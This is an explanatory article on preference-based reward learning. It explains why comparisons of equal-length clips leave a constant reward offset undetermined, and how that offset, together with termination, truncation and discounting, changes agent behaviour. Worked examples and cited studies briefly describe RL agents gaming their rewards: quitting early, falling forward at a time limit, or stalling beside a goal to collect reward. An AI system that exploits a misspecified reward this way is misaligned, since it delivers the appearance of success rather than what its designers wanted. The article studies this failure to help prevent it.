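# Constant reward offsets, episode length and termination in preference-based reward learning

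## How is a reward function learned from comparisons of short clips?

Reinforcement learning methods train a computer program, called an agent, to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated or real robot. At each step, it observes the state of the environment (the angles of the robot's joints, for example), chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of each action. Training adjusts the policy to make the total reward as large as possible.

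Usually an engineer writes the reward function, the rule that assigns a reward to each step. In preference-based reinforcement learning, people instead watch pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and say which clip they prefer, and a learning algorithm looks for a reward function that would account for their answers. Two groups introduced the approach independently in 2011, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). The term "reinforcement learning from human feedback" came later, and many researchers now use it for a wider range of methods, including the fine-tuning of large language models.

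### A corridor with a goal and a pit

An example environment is a corridor of three cells, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right. A goal lies beyond the right end and a pit beyond the left end, and reaching either one ends the run. The agent starts in cell 1 and at each step may move left, move right or wait. Stepping into the goal earns +4, stepping into the pit earns −10, and every other step, including waiting, earns −1.

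An episode is one run from start to finish, and its return is the sum of its rewards. The direct route to the goal takes three steps and has a return of 2.

| Behaviour from cell 1 | Rewards | Steps | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right, right | −1, −1, +4 | 3 | 2 |
| Wait once, then right three times | −1, −1, −1, +4 | 4 | 1 |
| Left, into the pit | −10 | 1 | −10 |
| Wait for ever | −1, −1, −1, … | no end | falls without limit |

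Each wait gives a reward of −1, so the best policy is to move right in every cell. Designers of mazes and similar tasks often use such a small penalty per step to make the agent finish quickly.

Another way to make the agent hurry is to discount later rewards. A reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γ to the power k, where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 the direct route returns −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 4, or 1.34, and with γ = 1 the return is the undiscounted sum in the table. Murphy (2024) explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that discounting keeps the return finite when an episode could go on for ever, and favours reaching a goal sooner. With γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to get it and 0.84 if it needs 17. One can also read 1 − γ as the assumed probability that the interaction ends at the next step.

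### How episodes end

In the corridor, an episode ends because of something that happens in the task. This is termination. A robot that falls over or a game that the agent wins also terminates the episode. (In the mathematics, a terminated episode often continues on paper in an absorbing state, an imaginary state that the agent never leaves and that earns 0 at every step.)

Truncation happens when an episode ends only because it reaches a time limit. An agent that waits in cell 1 would wait forever, so a researcher stops the run after, say, 100 steps. The agent could have carried on, because nothing in the corridor changed at step 100.

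Training should treat termination and truncation differently because most algorithms estimate the reward still to come. That estimate should be zero after a termination, but after a truncation it should be the reward the agent would have earned had the episode continued. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024), a paper on a widely used library of training environments, illustrates this with a car race over a set number of laps. If the end of the last lap is a termination, the agent may cross the line in a way that would cause a crash a moment later, because the episode ends before the crash. If it is a truncation, the agent learns to finish as though it had to keep racing.

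Real training runs show the same contrast. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated one-legged robot, the Hopper, to move forward. When they made the time limit part of the task and showed the agent how much time remained, it learned to throw itself forward at the end and fall, to gain a little extra distance. When they treated the limit as an interruption instead, an agent trained only in 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps.

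Authors define termination and truncation slightly differently. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, part of the same library's documentation, treats a time limit that belongs to the task itself, like the final whistle in football, as a termination. Here, truncation means any ending caused by a time limit alone.

A task has a fixed horizon if every episode lasts the same number of steps whatever the agent does, and a variable horizon if the agent's behaviour affects how long the episode lasts. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) give an exact test for a variable horizon, which is that runs of different lengths are possible from at least one state. The documentation of *imitation*, a software library for reward learning and imitation learning, gives examples from standard benchmarks. MountainCar and CartPole have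 variable horizons, since a MountainCar episode ends in success when a car reaches the top of a hill and a CartPole episode ends in failure when a balanced pole falls. HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, has a fixed horizon.

The corridor has a variable horizon because an episode from cell 1 can last one step or a thousand. A time limit of, say, 100 steps does not change this, because the agent can still finish in three.

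### Why ask for comparisons?

Writing a reward function by hand is harder than the corridor example suggests. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which most later research builds on, point out that it is unclear what function of a robot's sensor readings would represent a clean table or a well-scrambled egg. A rough guess tends to produce behaviour that scores well without achieving what the designer wanted. Kaufmann and colleagues list failures of this kind, including an agent that quit a game early to escape negative rewards.

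Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare a small sample of the agent's behaviour, and used a learned reward function to judge the rest. They found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Scoring all of the agent's behaviour as it happens would also take too much human time, because training can require hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Demonstrations are hard to obtain for some tasks, since few people can show how to steer a body with many joints and a non-human shape.

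### The three steps

The first step is to let the current policy act in the environment and cut short sequences of consecutive steps, called segments, from the record. A segment's length is its number of steps. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the segments were shown as film clips of one to two seconds. Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole runs. Short clips let the team gather about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times as much human time. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) still justifies using segments on the grounds that nobody can sensibly compare two car journeys that each last for hours.

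A person watches two clips and says whether the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they can't be compared. The program discards the pairs that can't be compared and stores the rest. The contractors hired by Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds on an average pair. To make good use of that time, the program trained several reward models at once and picked the pairs on which their predictions differed most, although in some tasks this did worse than picking pairs at random.

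The third step is to fit a reward function to the stored answers. No answer contains a reward, so the fitting needs an assumption about how rewards give rise to preferences. The usual one begins with the partial return of a segment, which is the sum of the rewards within it. Call the two segments A and B and the reward function r. The partial-return model then says

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(sum of r over A − sum of r over B),

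where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). The logistic function turns any difference into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, a difference of 1 gives about 0.73, and large differences push the probability towards 0 or 1. The person who answers is therefore noisy in a particular way, almost always right about big differences and close to guessing about small ones.

The formula is a version of the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

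Suppose a person compares two segments from the corridor, each two steps long. In segment A, the agent moves from cell 2 to cell 3 and then into the goal, for a partial return of −1 + 4 = 3. In segment B, it waits twice in cell 1, for a partial return of −2. The difference is 5, and logistic(5) is 0.993. If people's preferences follow the corridor's rewards, about 993 answers in 1,000 will favour A.

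Now suppose the rewards are unknown and the program has to estimate them from such answers. It starts with a guess, r̂, usually a neural network that takes a state and an action and outputs a number. For each stored answer, the program computes the probability that r̂ gives to that answer and takes the negative natural logarithm. The sum over all answers is the cross-entropy loss. When r̂ gives A a probability of 0.993, an answer in favour of A adds only 0.007 to the loss, while an answer in favour of B adds 5.007. A tie counts as half an answer for A and half for B. The program then adjusts r̂ in small steps to reduce the loss, which amounts to looking for the reward function that makes the recorded answers most probable.

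One mistaken click can therefore add as much to the loss as hundreds of sensible answers. Christiano and colleagues reduced this effect by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the pair. Under that assumption, the surprising vote for B adds a loss of 2.88 instead of 5.007. They also left discounting out of the formula, which assumes that people don't care when in a clip something good happens, and noted that a discounted sum would also have been reasonable.

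### How good is the assumption?

Assmus and colleagues describe the partial-return model as the assumption in most of the literature. *PrefO2O* (2026), a method for carrying preferences learned from stored data over into live training, still uses it, with summed rewards, the Bradley–Terry formula and a cross-entropy loss. In all these works, the two segments in a pair have the same number of steps.

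People may not judge clips by their summed rewards, though. In a third corridor segment, C, the agent walks from cell 1 to cell 3. Its partial return is −2, the same as in segment B, where the agent waits twice in cell 1, so the model predicts an even split between B and C. Most people would surely pick C because the agent makes progress. Knox and colleagues raise this objection with a similar pair of clips and propose a regret model, in which people prefer the segment that departs less from the best possible decisions. Assmus and colleagues keep the summed rewards but add an estimate of what the agent will earn after the clip stops. Both proposals concern what people have in mind when they answer. Knox and colleagues leave the procedure around the formula much the same, while Assmus and colleagues train the policy from the comparisons without fitting a reward function.

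### Training on the fitted reward

Once r̂ can assign a reward to any step, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm uses those rewards to improve the agent's policy. Christiano and colleagues ran this training alongside the three steps above, so people kept judging new segments as the policy improved. Continuing to collect comparisons matters. When the team collected them all at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to very long rallies.

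The method worked with little human effort. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons brought the agents close to the performance of agents trained on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 human comparisons per game. Human judges spent between 30 minutes and five hours on each experiment and saw less than 1% of what the agents did. The researchers also taught the Hopper to do backflips, a task with no existing reward function, using 900 comparisons collected in less than an hour.

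People compare segments of equal length, but the agent maximises the return over a whole episode, whose length it may be able to choose. Suppose one fitted reward function gives −1 for an ordinary step in the corridor, and another adds 2 to every reward, including those for the goal and the pit, so that an ordinary step gives +1. Comparisons of equally long segments cannot distinguish the two functions. The first sends the agent straight to the goal, but under the second, without discounting, the agent can always increase its return by waiting one more step.

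## Why can equal-length comparisons not reveal a constant, and what sets it instead?

Take any reward function r and add an offset c to the reward of every step. The partial return of a segment with k steps rises by ck. When a person compares two segments of k steps each, both partial returns rise by the same ck, so the difference between them stays as it was:

If segments A and B both have k steps, adding a constant c to the reward at every step adds ck to both sums and leaves their difference unchanged: (sum of r over A + ck) − (sum of r over B + ck) = sum of r over A − sum of r over B.

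Under the partial-return model, the probability of an answer depends only on this difference. As Knox and colleagues point out, r and r + c therefore give the same probability to every answer about every such pair.

The partial returns were 3 for the corridor segment that ends in the goal and −2 for the segment of two waits. Adding c = 2 to each reward makes the rewards 1 and 6 in the goal segment and 1 and 1 in the other. The partial returns become 7 and 2, but their difference is still 5, so the predicted chance that a person prefers the goal segment is still 0.993.

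Discounting within the segment makes no difference. In the discounted version of the model, which Knox and colleagues also write out, the reward at step t counts γ^t times, with t running from 0 to k − 1. The offset then adds

c + cγ + cγ² + … + cγ^(k−1) = c(1 − γ^k) / (1 − γ)

to the partial return. This amount depends only on c, γ and k, so it is the same for both segments and cancels. With γ = 0.9 and c = 2, it is 3.8 for a two-step segment. The goal segment goes from 2.6 to 6.4, the two waits go from −1.9 to 1.9, and the difference is 4.5 before and after.

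The proof requires the two segments to have the same number of steps and every step to receive the offset. It does not require the logistic function, because c is undetermined under any formula that depends only on the difference in partial returns. This includes the version in which Christiano and colleagues assume that people answer at random 10% of the time.

### More answers and better fitting

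Collecting more answers cannot reveal the constant, because r̂ + c and r̂ have the same loss on any set of answers, whatever its size. Knox and colleagues state their result for the most favourable case, an infinite dataset in which every pair of segments of the chosen length appears infinitely often. Even then, the partial-return model can fit the answers perfectly with a reward function whose best policies are wrong.

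Testing a reward model on held-out comparisons cannot reveal the constant either, for the same reason. Christiano and colleagues held back a fraction 1/e (about 37%) of the comparisons for each reward model and measured the loss on them to guard against overfitting. Two reward functions that differ only by a constant have the same loss on this test.

Asking about the pairs on which several reward models disagree doesn't reveal the constant either. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), a later version of the method that needs fewer comparisons, sometimes chose pairs this way, as Christiano and colleagues had. Suppose one model gives every step a reward 2 higher than another model does, so that an ordinary step gets +1 instead of −1. Both models predict the same answer to every equal-length comparison, so looking for disagreement can't detect the difference between them.

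Noise in people's answers can reveal the differences between partial returns, but not the constant. If people always chose the segment with the higher partial return, their answers would show only the order of the partial returns. With logistic noise, the frequencies also show how far apart they are. For example, if people choose the goal segment 993 times in 1,000, the difference is about 5. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) make this point in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, and warn that it relies heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form. With enough noisy answers, a program can learn that a step into the goal is worth 5 more than an ordinary step and a step into the pit 9 less, but those differences fit rewards of −1, 4 and −10 as well as they fit 1, 6 and −8.

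The arithmetic of training shows the same thing from another side. Suppose the reward model is linear, so that it multiplies each feature of a step by a weight, adds up the products and then adds a constant term b. Let P be the predicted probability that a person prefers segment A to segment B, and let y be the recorded answer, which is 1 for A, 0 for B and 0.5 for a tie. The derivative of the loss with respect to b is

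(P − y) × (number of steps in A − number of steps in B).

With equal lengths, the second factor is zero, so the derivative for the constant term is zero. Gradient descent, the standard fitting method, changes each parameter in proportion to the derivative for that parameter, so the constant term keeps its initial value however wrong the predictions are. Many neural networks also add a constant like b to their output as a last step, and the derivative for that constant is zero too.

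### Clips of different lengths

If the segments differ in length, the second factor is no longer zero. Suppose a person compares a clip of two ordinary corridor steps with a clip of three. With an offset of c, each step is worth −1 + c, so the partial returns are 2(−1 + c) and 3(−1 + c). The first minus the second is 1 − c, so the model predicts that the person prefers the shorter clip with probability logistic(1 − c), which is 0.73 when c = 0 and 0.27 when c = 2. A few hundred answers to this question would distinguish the two reward functions, if people judge by summed reward.

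Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if people compare segments of every length, and their answers follow the model exactly, unlimited data determine the reward of every step that can occur. Their proof allows an empty segment, which has a partial return of 0. A person would prefer a single ordinary step to an empty segment with probability logistic(−1 + c), and that probability alone determines the step's reward.

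The theorem describes an ideal source of data, since nobody can watch an empty clip. Skalse and colleagues leave restrictions on segment length, such as a minimum and a maximum, to future research. In practice, both segments in a pair usually have the same length, which is the tightest restriction possible.

### Setting the mean to zero

A trained reward model outputs specific numbers, so if the comparisons don't determine the constant, some other part of the procedure must.

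Christiano and colleagues set the constant by convention, shifting the learned rewards to a mean of zero and rescaling them to a fixed standard deviation. They describe this as a typical preprocessing step and say it suits their method particularly well, because the comparisons leave the position of the rewards "underdetermined".

To see the effect of this convention in the corridor, suppose an untrained agent produces 20 steps, of which 16 are ordinary, 1 leads into the goal and 3 lead into the pit. This batch is realistic because an agent that starts from cell 1 and chooses randomly among left, right and wait reaches the goal in one run out of four, and its runs last 4.5 steps on average.

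Suppose also that the reward model has learned all the differences correctly. With the true rewards, the 20 steps add up to −16 + 4 − 30 = −42, and the mean is −2.1. Normalisation therefore adds 2.1 to every reward. An ordinary step now earns +1.1, the goal +6.1 and the pit −7.9. The result is the same if fitting left a different constant in the rewards, because subtracting the mean removes it.

Dividing by the standard deviation, 3.49, turns the three rewards into 0.32, 1.75 and −2.26. Dividing by a positive number cannot change a sign, so the ordinary step's reward stays positive. The same holds when rewards are rescaled to the standard deviations that Christiano and colleagues chose, 1 for the simulated robots and 0.05 for Atari games.

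Other batches give other offsets:

| Source of the 20 steps | Ordinary | Goal | Pit | Mean of true rewards | Ordinary step after subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained agent | 16 | 1 | 3 | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| Untrained agent, one fall fewer | 17 | 1 | 2 | −1.65 | +0.65 |
| Agent that only waits | 20 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Agent that heads straight for the goal | 14 | 6 | 0 | +0.5 | −1.5 |

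The last column follows from g, the share of steps that lead into the goal, and p, the share that lead into the pit. The mean true reward is −1 + 5g − 9p, and subtracting it leaves an ordinary step with a reward of 9p − 5g. This reward is positive whenever the batch contains more than five falls for every nine successes. Its sign determines whether the agent gains by waiting in the undiscounted corridor, and it depends on how skilful the agent was when the researchers took the average.

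In a task that can end, an agent earns 0 per step after termination. Setting the mean reward to zero therefore assumes that an average step of the agent's current behaviour is worth exactly as much as having stopped. There is no obvious reason why this should be true of an untrained agent and stay true as it improves.

### A constant that drifts

The mean depends on behaviour, which changes during training, so the offset can change too. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) normalised the rewards again every 100,000 agent steps, or about 500 times in a run of 50 million steps. They took the mean over all the clips in their store of comparisons, which grew from 500 pairs to 6,800 in the longest schedule. Each new group of clips came from the latest policy.

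Keeping the old clips slows the drift but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the store already holds 20 steps from the untrained corridor agent, and we add 20 steps from an agent that heads straight for the goal. The mean true reward over all 40 steps is −0.8, so an ordinary step now gets −0.2 instead of +1.1. This change can happen even if the people comparing the clips answer consistently throughout.

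Ibarz and colleagues say they normalise rewards because they found training very sensitive to reward scale. They chose a standard deviation of 0.05 by experiment. Normalising also resets the constant each time.

A changing offset also complicates algorithms that learn from stored experience. If the program saved a reward with each step, the stored rewards would soon have many different offsets. Lee and colleagues avoid this by recomputing all stored rewards whenever the reward model changes. Ibarz and colleagues compute rewards afresh each time the program draws steps from the store. Either way, all the steps the agent is learning from at any moment share one offset, though that offset may change later.

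Christiano and colleagues also used normalisation when combining several reward models. They normalised each model separately before averaging the outputs, which removed the constants that the individual models had picked up in training.

### A penalty on large rewards

Hejna and Sadigh (2023) set the constant in *Inverse Preference Learning* by adding an L2 penalty to the loss. The penalty is the average of the squared rewards multiplied by a positive number λ.

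Their method has no separate reward model. It learns the expected return after each action in each state and derives the rewards from those returns. The free constant can then disrupt training. In a task that never ends, adding c to every reward raises every expected return by c / (1 − γ), or 100c when γ = 0.99, without changing the loss from the comparisons. Hejna and Sadigh explain that the expected returns can keep rising this way without reaching a maximum. With the penalty, the best solution is unique, at least when the program stores a separate value for each state and action.

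Hejna and Sadigh also ran the method without the penalty. The normalised score fell from 73.6 to 10.4 on one set of recordings of the Hopper robot, and from 57.6 to 13.8 on a robot-arm task. They think exploding estimates are the likely cause. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of the constant, because the penalty also limits the differences between rewards.

For any positive λ, the penalty selects the constant that makes the mean reward zero, as long as the model can shift all its rewards together. This is because the average squared reward equals the variance of the rewards plus the square of their mean, and adding a constant to every reward changes the mean but not the variance or the comparison loss.

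The L2 penalty gives the same result as zero-mean normalisation over whatever data it covers. If it covers the 20 steps of the untrained corridor agent and λ is small, an ordinary step gets a reward of almost +1.1. Hejna and Sadigh give equal weight to the comparison data and to a second set of behaviour that nobody has compared. In a task like the corridor, a different weighting would produce a different constant.

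Hejna and Sadigh consider the centring a benefit because rewards near zero can make reinforcement learning work better. Ibarz and colleagues, who add a similar term to their loss, describe it as a prior: before seeing any answers, they assume that rewards follow a bell curve centred on zero. For most purposes this harmlessly prevents extreme values, but in a task with a variable horizon it is also an assumption about whether it is good for an episode to continue.

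Christiano and colleagues, like Ibarz and colleagues, also penalise the network's squared weights, which can select a different constant. Take a simple corridor model with three weights, one for each kind of step, where each weight is the reward for that step. A small penalty on the squared weights makes the three weights average zero, no matter how often each kind of step occurs. The true rewards −1, 4 and −10 average −2.33, so the ordinary step, whose true reward is −1, gets about +1.33. In the two Atari projects and the robotics experiments, the later normalisation overrides any constant set this way.

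### A bounded output

Lee and colleagues pass their reward model's output through tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. They say they do this, and average three models, to make reward learning more stable.

A bound on the rewards limits the constant but doesn't always determine it. Suppose rewards must lie between −1 and 1, and those that fit the answers differ by at most 0.5. The lowest can then be anywhere from −1 to 0.5, and the comparisons don't favour any value in that range. If the rewards are spread over a wider range than the bound allows, no constant shift can bring them all within it while preserving their differences.

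This happens in the corridor, where the true rewards span 14 units, from −10 to 4, but the bounded model's rewards can span only 2. Suppose some pairs in the dataset compare two waits with a segment that ends in the goal, and the others compare two waits with an ordinary step followed by a fall into the pit. Answers that follow the true rewards are almost unanimous in both cases. The model fits them best by pushing the goal's reward towards +1 and the pit's towards −1, with the ordinary step's somewhere in between.

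If goal pairs and pit pairs are equally common, the ordinary step's value ends up at about 0.02. If goal pairs are twice as common, it ends up at about −0.45, because a lower value widens the gap to the goal. If pit pairs are twice as common, it ends up at about +0.49. The answers influence the constant in this case, but only because the model cannot fit them properly. The same person with the same opinions can produce a positive or a negative constant, depending on which clips the program shows.

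Some researchers apply tanh only after fitting the reward model. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026), for example, describes a reward model for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The paper cuts off the most extreme 1% of rewards at each end, divides the rest by a scale factor and applies tanh "to improve numerical stability".

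Used like this, tanh leaves a reward of 0 at 0, so it preserves the zero point the fitting produced. But it compresses large rewards more than small ones, so an arbitrary constant can also distort the differences between rewards. With a scale factor of 5, the corridor's true rewards for an ordinary step and the goal become −0.20 and 0.66, which are 0.86 apart. If 2 is added to both rewards first, they become 0.20 and 0.83, which are only 0.64 apart. The two versions fit equal-length comparisons equally well before the compression, but after it they differ in how much more reward the goal gives than an ordinary step.

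### Where training starts

If a programmer uses none of these devices, the constant depends on how the reward model is initialized. Ibarz and colleagues mention that their reward model predicts small random values before it is trained on any comparisons, so the agent's first rewards are close to zero for every kind of step.

For example, suppose the three weights in the corridor model start at zero and are trained by plain gradient descent. An answer in favour of the goal segment over two waits raises the weight for the goal and lowers the weight for an ordinary step by the same amount. Every other comparison of equally long segments also leaves the sum of the three weights unchanged, so it stays at zero throughout training. Once the differences between the weights are correct, the weights are 1.33 for an ordinary step, 6.33 for the goal and −7.67 for the pit.

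Another programmer might describe the same steps with one constant term for all steps and extra weights for the goal and the pit. The constant term starts at zero and stays at zero, so an ordinary step gets 0, the goal 5 and the pit −9. Both models predict every comparison identically, and they differ only because the programmers wrote the features differently.

The fitting algorithm also matters. Lee and colleagues and Ibarz and colleagues used Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Under Adam, the changes to the three weights need not cancel, so their sum can drift away from zero. In a deep network, the comparisons do not change the final constant term, but changes in the layers below can still raise or lower all the outputs together. The random starting values, the size of the network and when training stops may therefore affect the result.

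### The constant in recent research

Papers describe this well-known problem in different ways. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) treats the constant shift as an identifiability problem of the partial-return model, one that certain pairs of segments can reduce. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) states that comparisons fix only the relative order of clips and do not uniquely identify the reward of each step. Its model also learns to predict the reasons people attach to their choices, but the separate loss for this task is computed from the reason labels and puts no direct condition on the constant.

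*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) works through an example in which an engine's owner decides whether to keep or replace it. The engine is in either a low or a high state. Keeping it is worth 1 in the low state and 0.2 in the high state, and replacing it is worth −0.5 in both. A person compares the two actions within each state. These comparisons show that keeping is worth 1.5 more than replacing in the low state and 0.7 more in the high state, but they don't show the level of reward in either state.

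The survey then applies direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on comparisons and infers the reward from how the policy differs from a reference policy. This gives rewards of 0.24 and −1.26 in the low state, and 0.30 and −0.40 in the high state. The difference between the two rewards is correct in each state, but the levels have shifted by −0.76 in the low state and +0.10 in the high state, by amounts that depend partly on how often the reference policy kept the engine. Researchers who train language models also have to choose a zero point, and *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) sets it at the reward of a reference answer.

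Knox and colleagues criticise their predecessors for not discussing what choices such as normalisation, tanh and the L2 penalty assume about people's wishes. The criticism seems fair, since the reasons given for these techniques mostly concern stable training. A technique can stabilise training and still give an ordinary step in the corridor a reward with the wrong sign.

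## When does the constant change what the agent should do?

Adding an offset c to every reward raises the return of a T-step episode by cT. If chance affects how long episodes last, a policy's average return rises by c times the expected number of steps, written E[T]:

average return with the offset = average return without it + c × E[T].

For example, the untrained corridor agent's runs last 4.5 steps and have a return of −10 on average. An offset of 2 per step raises this average return to −1. The direct route to the goal lasts 3 steps, so the same offset raises its return from 2 to 8.

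If all policies have the same expected episode length, the offset adds the same amount to each, so their ranking doesn't change. Knox and colleagues point out that this applies to continuing tasks, which never end, and to tasks with a fixed horizon. If the lengths differ, the agent is rewarded for longer episodes when the offset is positive and shorter ones when it is negative.

An offset has to be large enough to change the best policy, though. Two policies A and B swap places when c passes

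(return of A − return of B) / (expected length of B − expected length of A).

In the corridor, waiting once before heading for the goal lowers the return by 1 and adds one step, so waiting is worthwhile when c exceeds 1. Jumping into the pit from cell 1 lowers the return by 12 and saves two steps, so the pit is better when c is below −6. Between −6 and 1, the direct route is best.

### The corridor with different offsets

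An agent that enters the goal at step T takes T − 1 ordinary steps, each with reward c − 1, and one final step with reward 4 + c. Its return is therefore 5 + (c − 1)T.

| Behaviour from cell 1 | Steps | True return | Return with c = −7 | Return with c = 0.5 | Return with c = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 3 | 2 | −19 | 3.5 | 8.3 |
| Wait once, then to the goal | 4 | 1 | −27 | 3 | 9.4 |
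| Enter the goal at step 100 | 100 | −95 | −795 | −45 | 115 |
| Left, into the pit | 1 | −10 | −17 | −9.5 | −7.9 |

The last column uses the offset of 2.1 that normalisation produced from 20 steps of an untrained agent's behaviour. With this offset the agent gains 1.1 from every extra step. If it has no time limit, there is no best moment to enter the goal, because one more wait always increases the return. With a limit of 100 steps and a clock, the best policy is to wait next to the goal and step in at the last moment. That earns 115 under the learned rewards and −95 under the true ones. (Pacing back and forth between cells 1 and 2 pays as well as standing still.)

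The agent still prefers the goal to the pit, and the reward model still predicts every equal-length comparison correctly, but the agent's timing is wrong. Knox and colleagues describe the same reversal in a grid task and say the problem arose "dramatically" in their experiments.

### How discounting moves the threshold

Discounting shrinks the effect of the offset on an episode just as it does on a segment. The average return rises by

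c × (1 − E[γ^T]) / (1 − γ).

The fraction that multiplies c is a discounted length, in which later steps count for less. With γ = 0.9, this length is 2.71 for the direct route and 10 for an endless episode.

Suppose the agent stands in cell 3, next to the goal. Entering now earns 4 + c. Waiting forever earns c − 1 per step, for a discounted total of 10(c − 1). Waiting leaves the corridor unchanged, so if one wait is worthwhile, so is the next, and the agent only has to compare entering now with never entering. Waiting is better when 10(c − 1) > 4 + c, or when c exceeds 14/9 (about 1.56). For other discount factors, the threshold is 1 + 5(1 − γ)/γ, which is 1.05 for γ = 0.99 and 6 for γ = 0.5.

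Discounting raises the threshold because delay now also shrinks the bonus for reaching the goal. But an offset of 2.1 is still too large at γ = 0.9, where the direct route earns 7.03 and waiting forever earns 11. The direct route is better only if the discount factor is below 0.82. At that discount factor, a reward 15 steps away counts for only 5% of its value, which would make the agent short-sighted in a larger task.

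With discounting, the spread of episode lengths matters as well as their average. Suppose one policy always lasts 3 steps and another lasts either 1 or 5 with equal probability. Both last 3 steps on average, but at γ = 0.9 their average discounted lengths are 2.71 and 2.55. A positive offset therefore adds slightly more to the first policy's expected return, although without discounting it would add the same amount to both.

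Repeated normalisation can undo the error. Once the agent has learned to wait, its new clips contain only ordinary steps, which lower the average offset towards 1. If the program keeps the 20 original steps and adds N steps of waiting, the offset becomes (42 + N)/(20 + N). At γ = 0.9, the offset falls below the threshold after 20 steps of waiting, and the agent starts heading for the goal. At γ = 0.99, this takes 416 steps. Without discounting, the agent never changes course, because the offset stays above 1 as long as the old clips remain in the store. This calculation assumes that the reward model has learned every difference correctly and that the program weights all stored steps equally.

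### When the agent should keep going

A negative offset causes the opposite error in tasks where the agent is supposed to last as long as possible, such as the pole-balancing task Cart Pole. The agent in Cart Pole usually receives +1 for every step until the pole tips too far or the cart leaves its track, with a time limit of 500 steps (Müller and Kudenko, 2025, *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*).

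Adding a constant c to the reward at each step changes the return of a T-step Cart Pole episode from T to (1 + c)T. The agent should still balance the pole for as long as it can if c is above −1, but if c is below −1 it should drop the pole as fast as it can, like the game-playing agent that quit early to avoid negative rewards.

Mountain Car, the hill-climbing task, gives a reward of −1 for every step, which is 2 less than Cart Pole's +1. The agent should therefore try to end the episode in Mountain Car and prolong it in Cart Pole. Under the partial-return model, comparisons of equally long clips can't show which of these aims a person has, because every ordinary step within a task has the same reward, so any two clips that run their full length are tied.

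Normalising to a mean of zero doesn't help here either. It subtracts 1 from each Cart Pole reward, which leaves 0 everywhere and makes all policies equally good. A fitted reward model would not be perfectly constant, so its small errors would determine what the agent did.

### Survival bonuses

Engineers who write rewards by hand often add an offset on purpose. In simulated walking tasks, they usually give the robot a survival bonus, a positive reward for each step until the episode ends. A fall ends the episode, so the robot stops receiving the bonus.

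In Gymnasium's documentation, the bonus for *Humanoid*, a simulated robot with two arms and two legs, is 5 per step. The reward also includes 1.25 times the robot's forward speed, minus small penalties for effort and contact forces. An episode terminates when the torso's height leaves the range from 1 to 2 metres, and is otherwise truncated after 1,000 steps. Gymnasium's *Hopper*, two-legged *Walker2d* and four-legged *Ant* each get a bonus of 1 per step.

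Without a bonus, a Humanoid that stood in place and moved its joints a little would lose reward at every step, so it would do better to fall over at once. A small bonus would prevent this, because the effort penalty is only 0.27 per step even with all 17 motors at full strength.

A bonus of 5 is much larger than needed to offset the penalties. The robot would have to move at 4 metres per second for its speed reward to equal the bonus. A Humanoid that stands still for 1,000 steps gets about 5,000. One that walks at 1 metre per second gets 6.25 per step, so it has to stay up for more than 800 steps to exceed that total. With a bonus of 1, it would have to stay up for only about 444 steps to do better than standing still. A larger bonus therefore makes the agent more cautious about anything that might cause a fall.

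Before version 5 of Gymnasium's Humanoid task, the robot received its bonus on every step, including the one at which it fell, so the bonus was an exact constant offset. Since version 5, the robot has received the bonus only on steps when it is healthy. This change removes one bonus per fall, but the incentive to last longer remains.

*Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) describes training robots with a method that makes random changes to a policy and moves it in the direction of the changes that increased the return. The paper reports that survival bonuses led this method to policies that made the robots stand still for a thousand steps. The researchers thought these policies were probably local optima, which means that small changes make them worse although a very different policy would be better. They subtracted the bonus from the rewards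 during training.

In *Learning to Locomote* (2020), removing the bonus made performance worse. The paper trained a simulated two-legged walker with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5, then tested all the policies without the bonus, since a larger bonus would otherwise have raised the score by itself. The default value of 1 did significantly better than the other two. With no bonus, the walker tended to fall forward and had great difficulty learning to walk. With a bonus of 5, it balanced but never took a step.

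The two teams used different algorithms, which may explain why they disagree about removing the bonus. Both describe the failures as local optima, so neither shows that the bonus changed the best policy. A walker that strides steadily for the whole episode probably has the highest return under all three bonuses. The bonus instead changed how easily the algorithm could find such a policy from the clumsy movements it started with.

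Newer robotics papers still add a constant reward at each step. *HuMBLE* (2026), a method that uses recordings of human motion to teach robots to move, does this to discourage "premature termination" and to keep the total reward positive.

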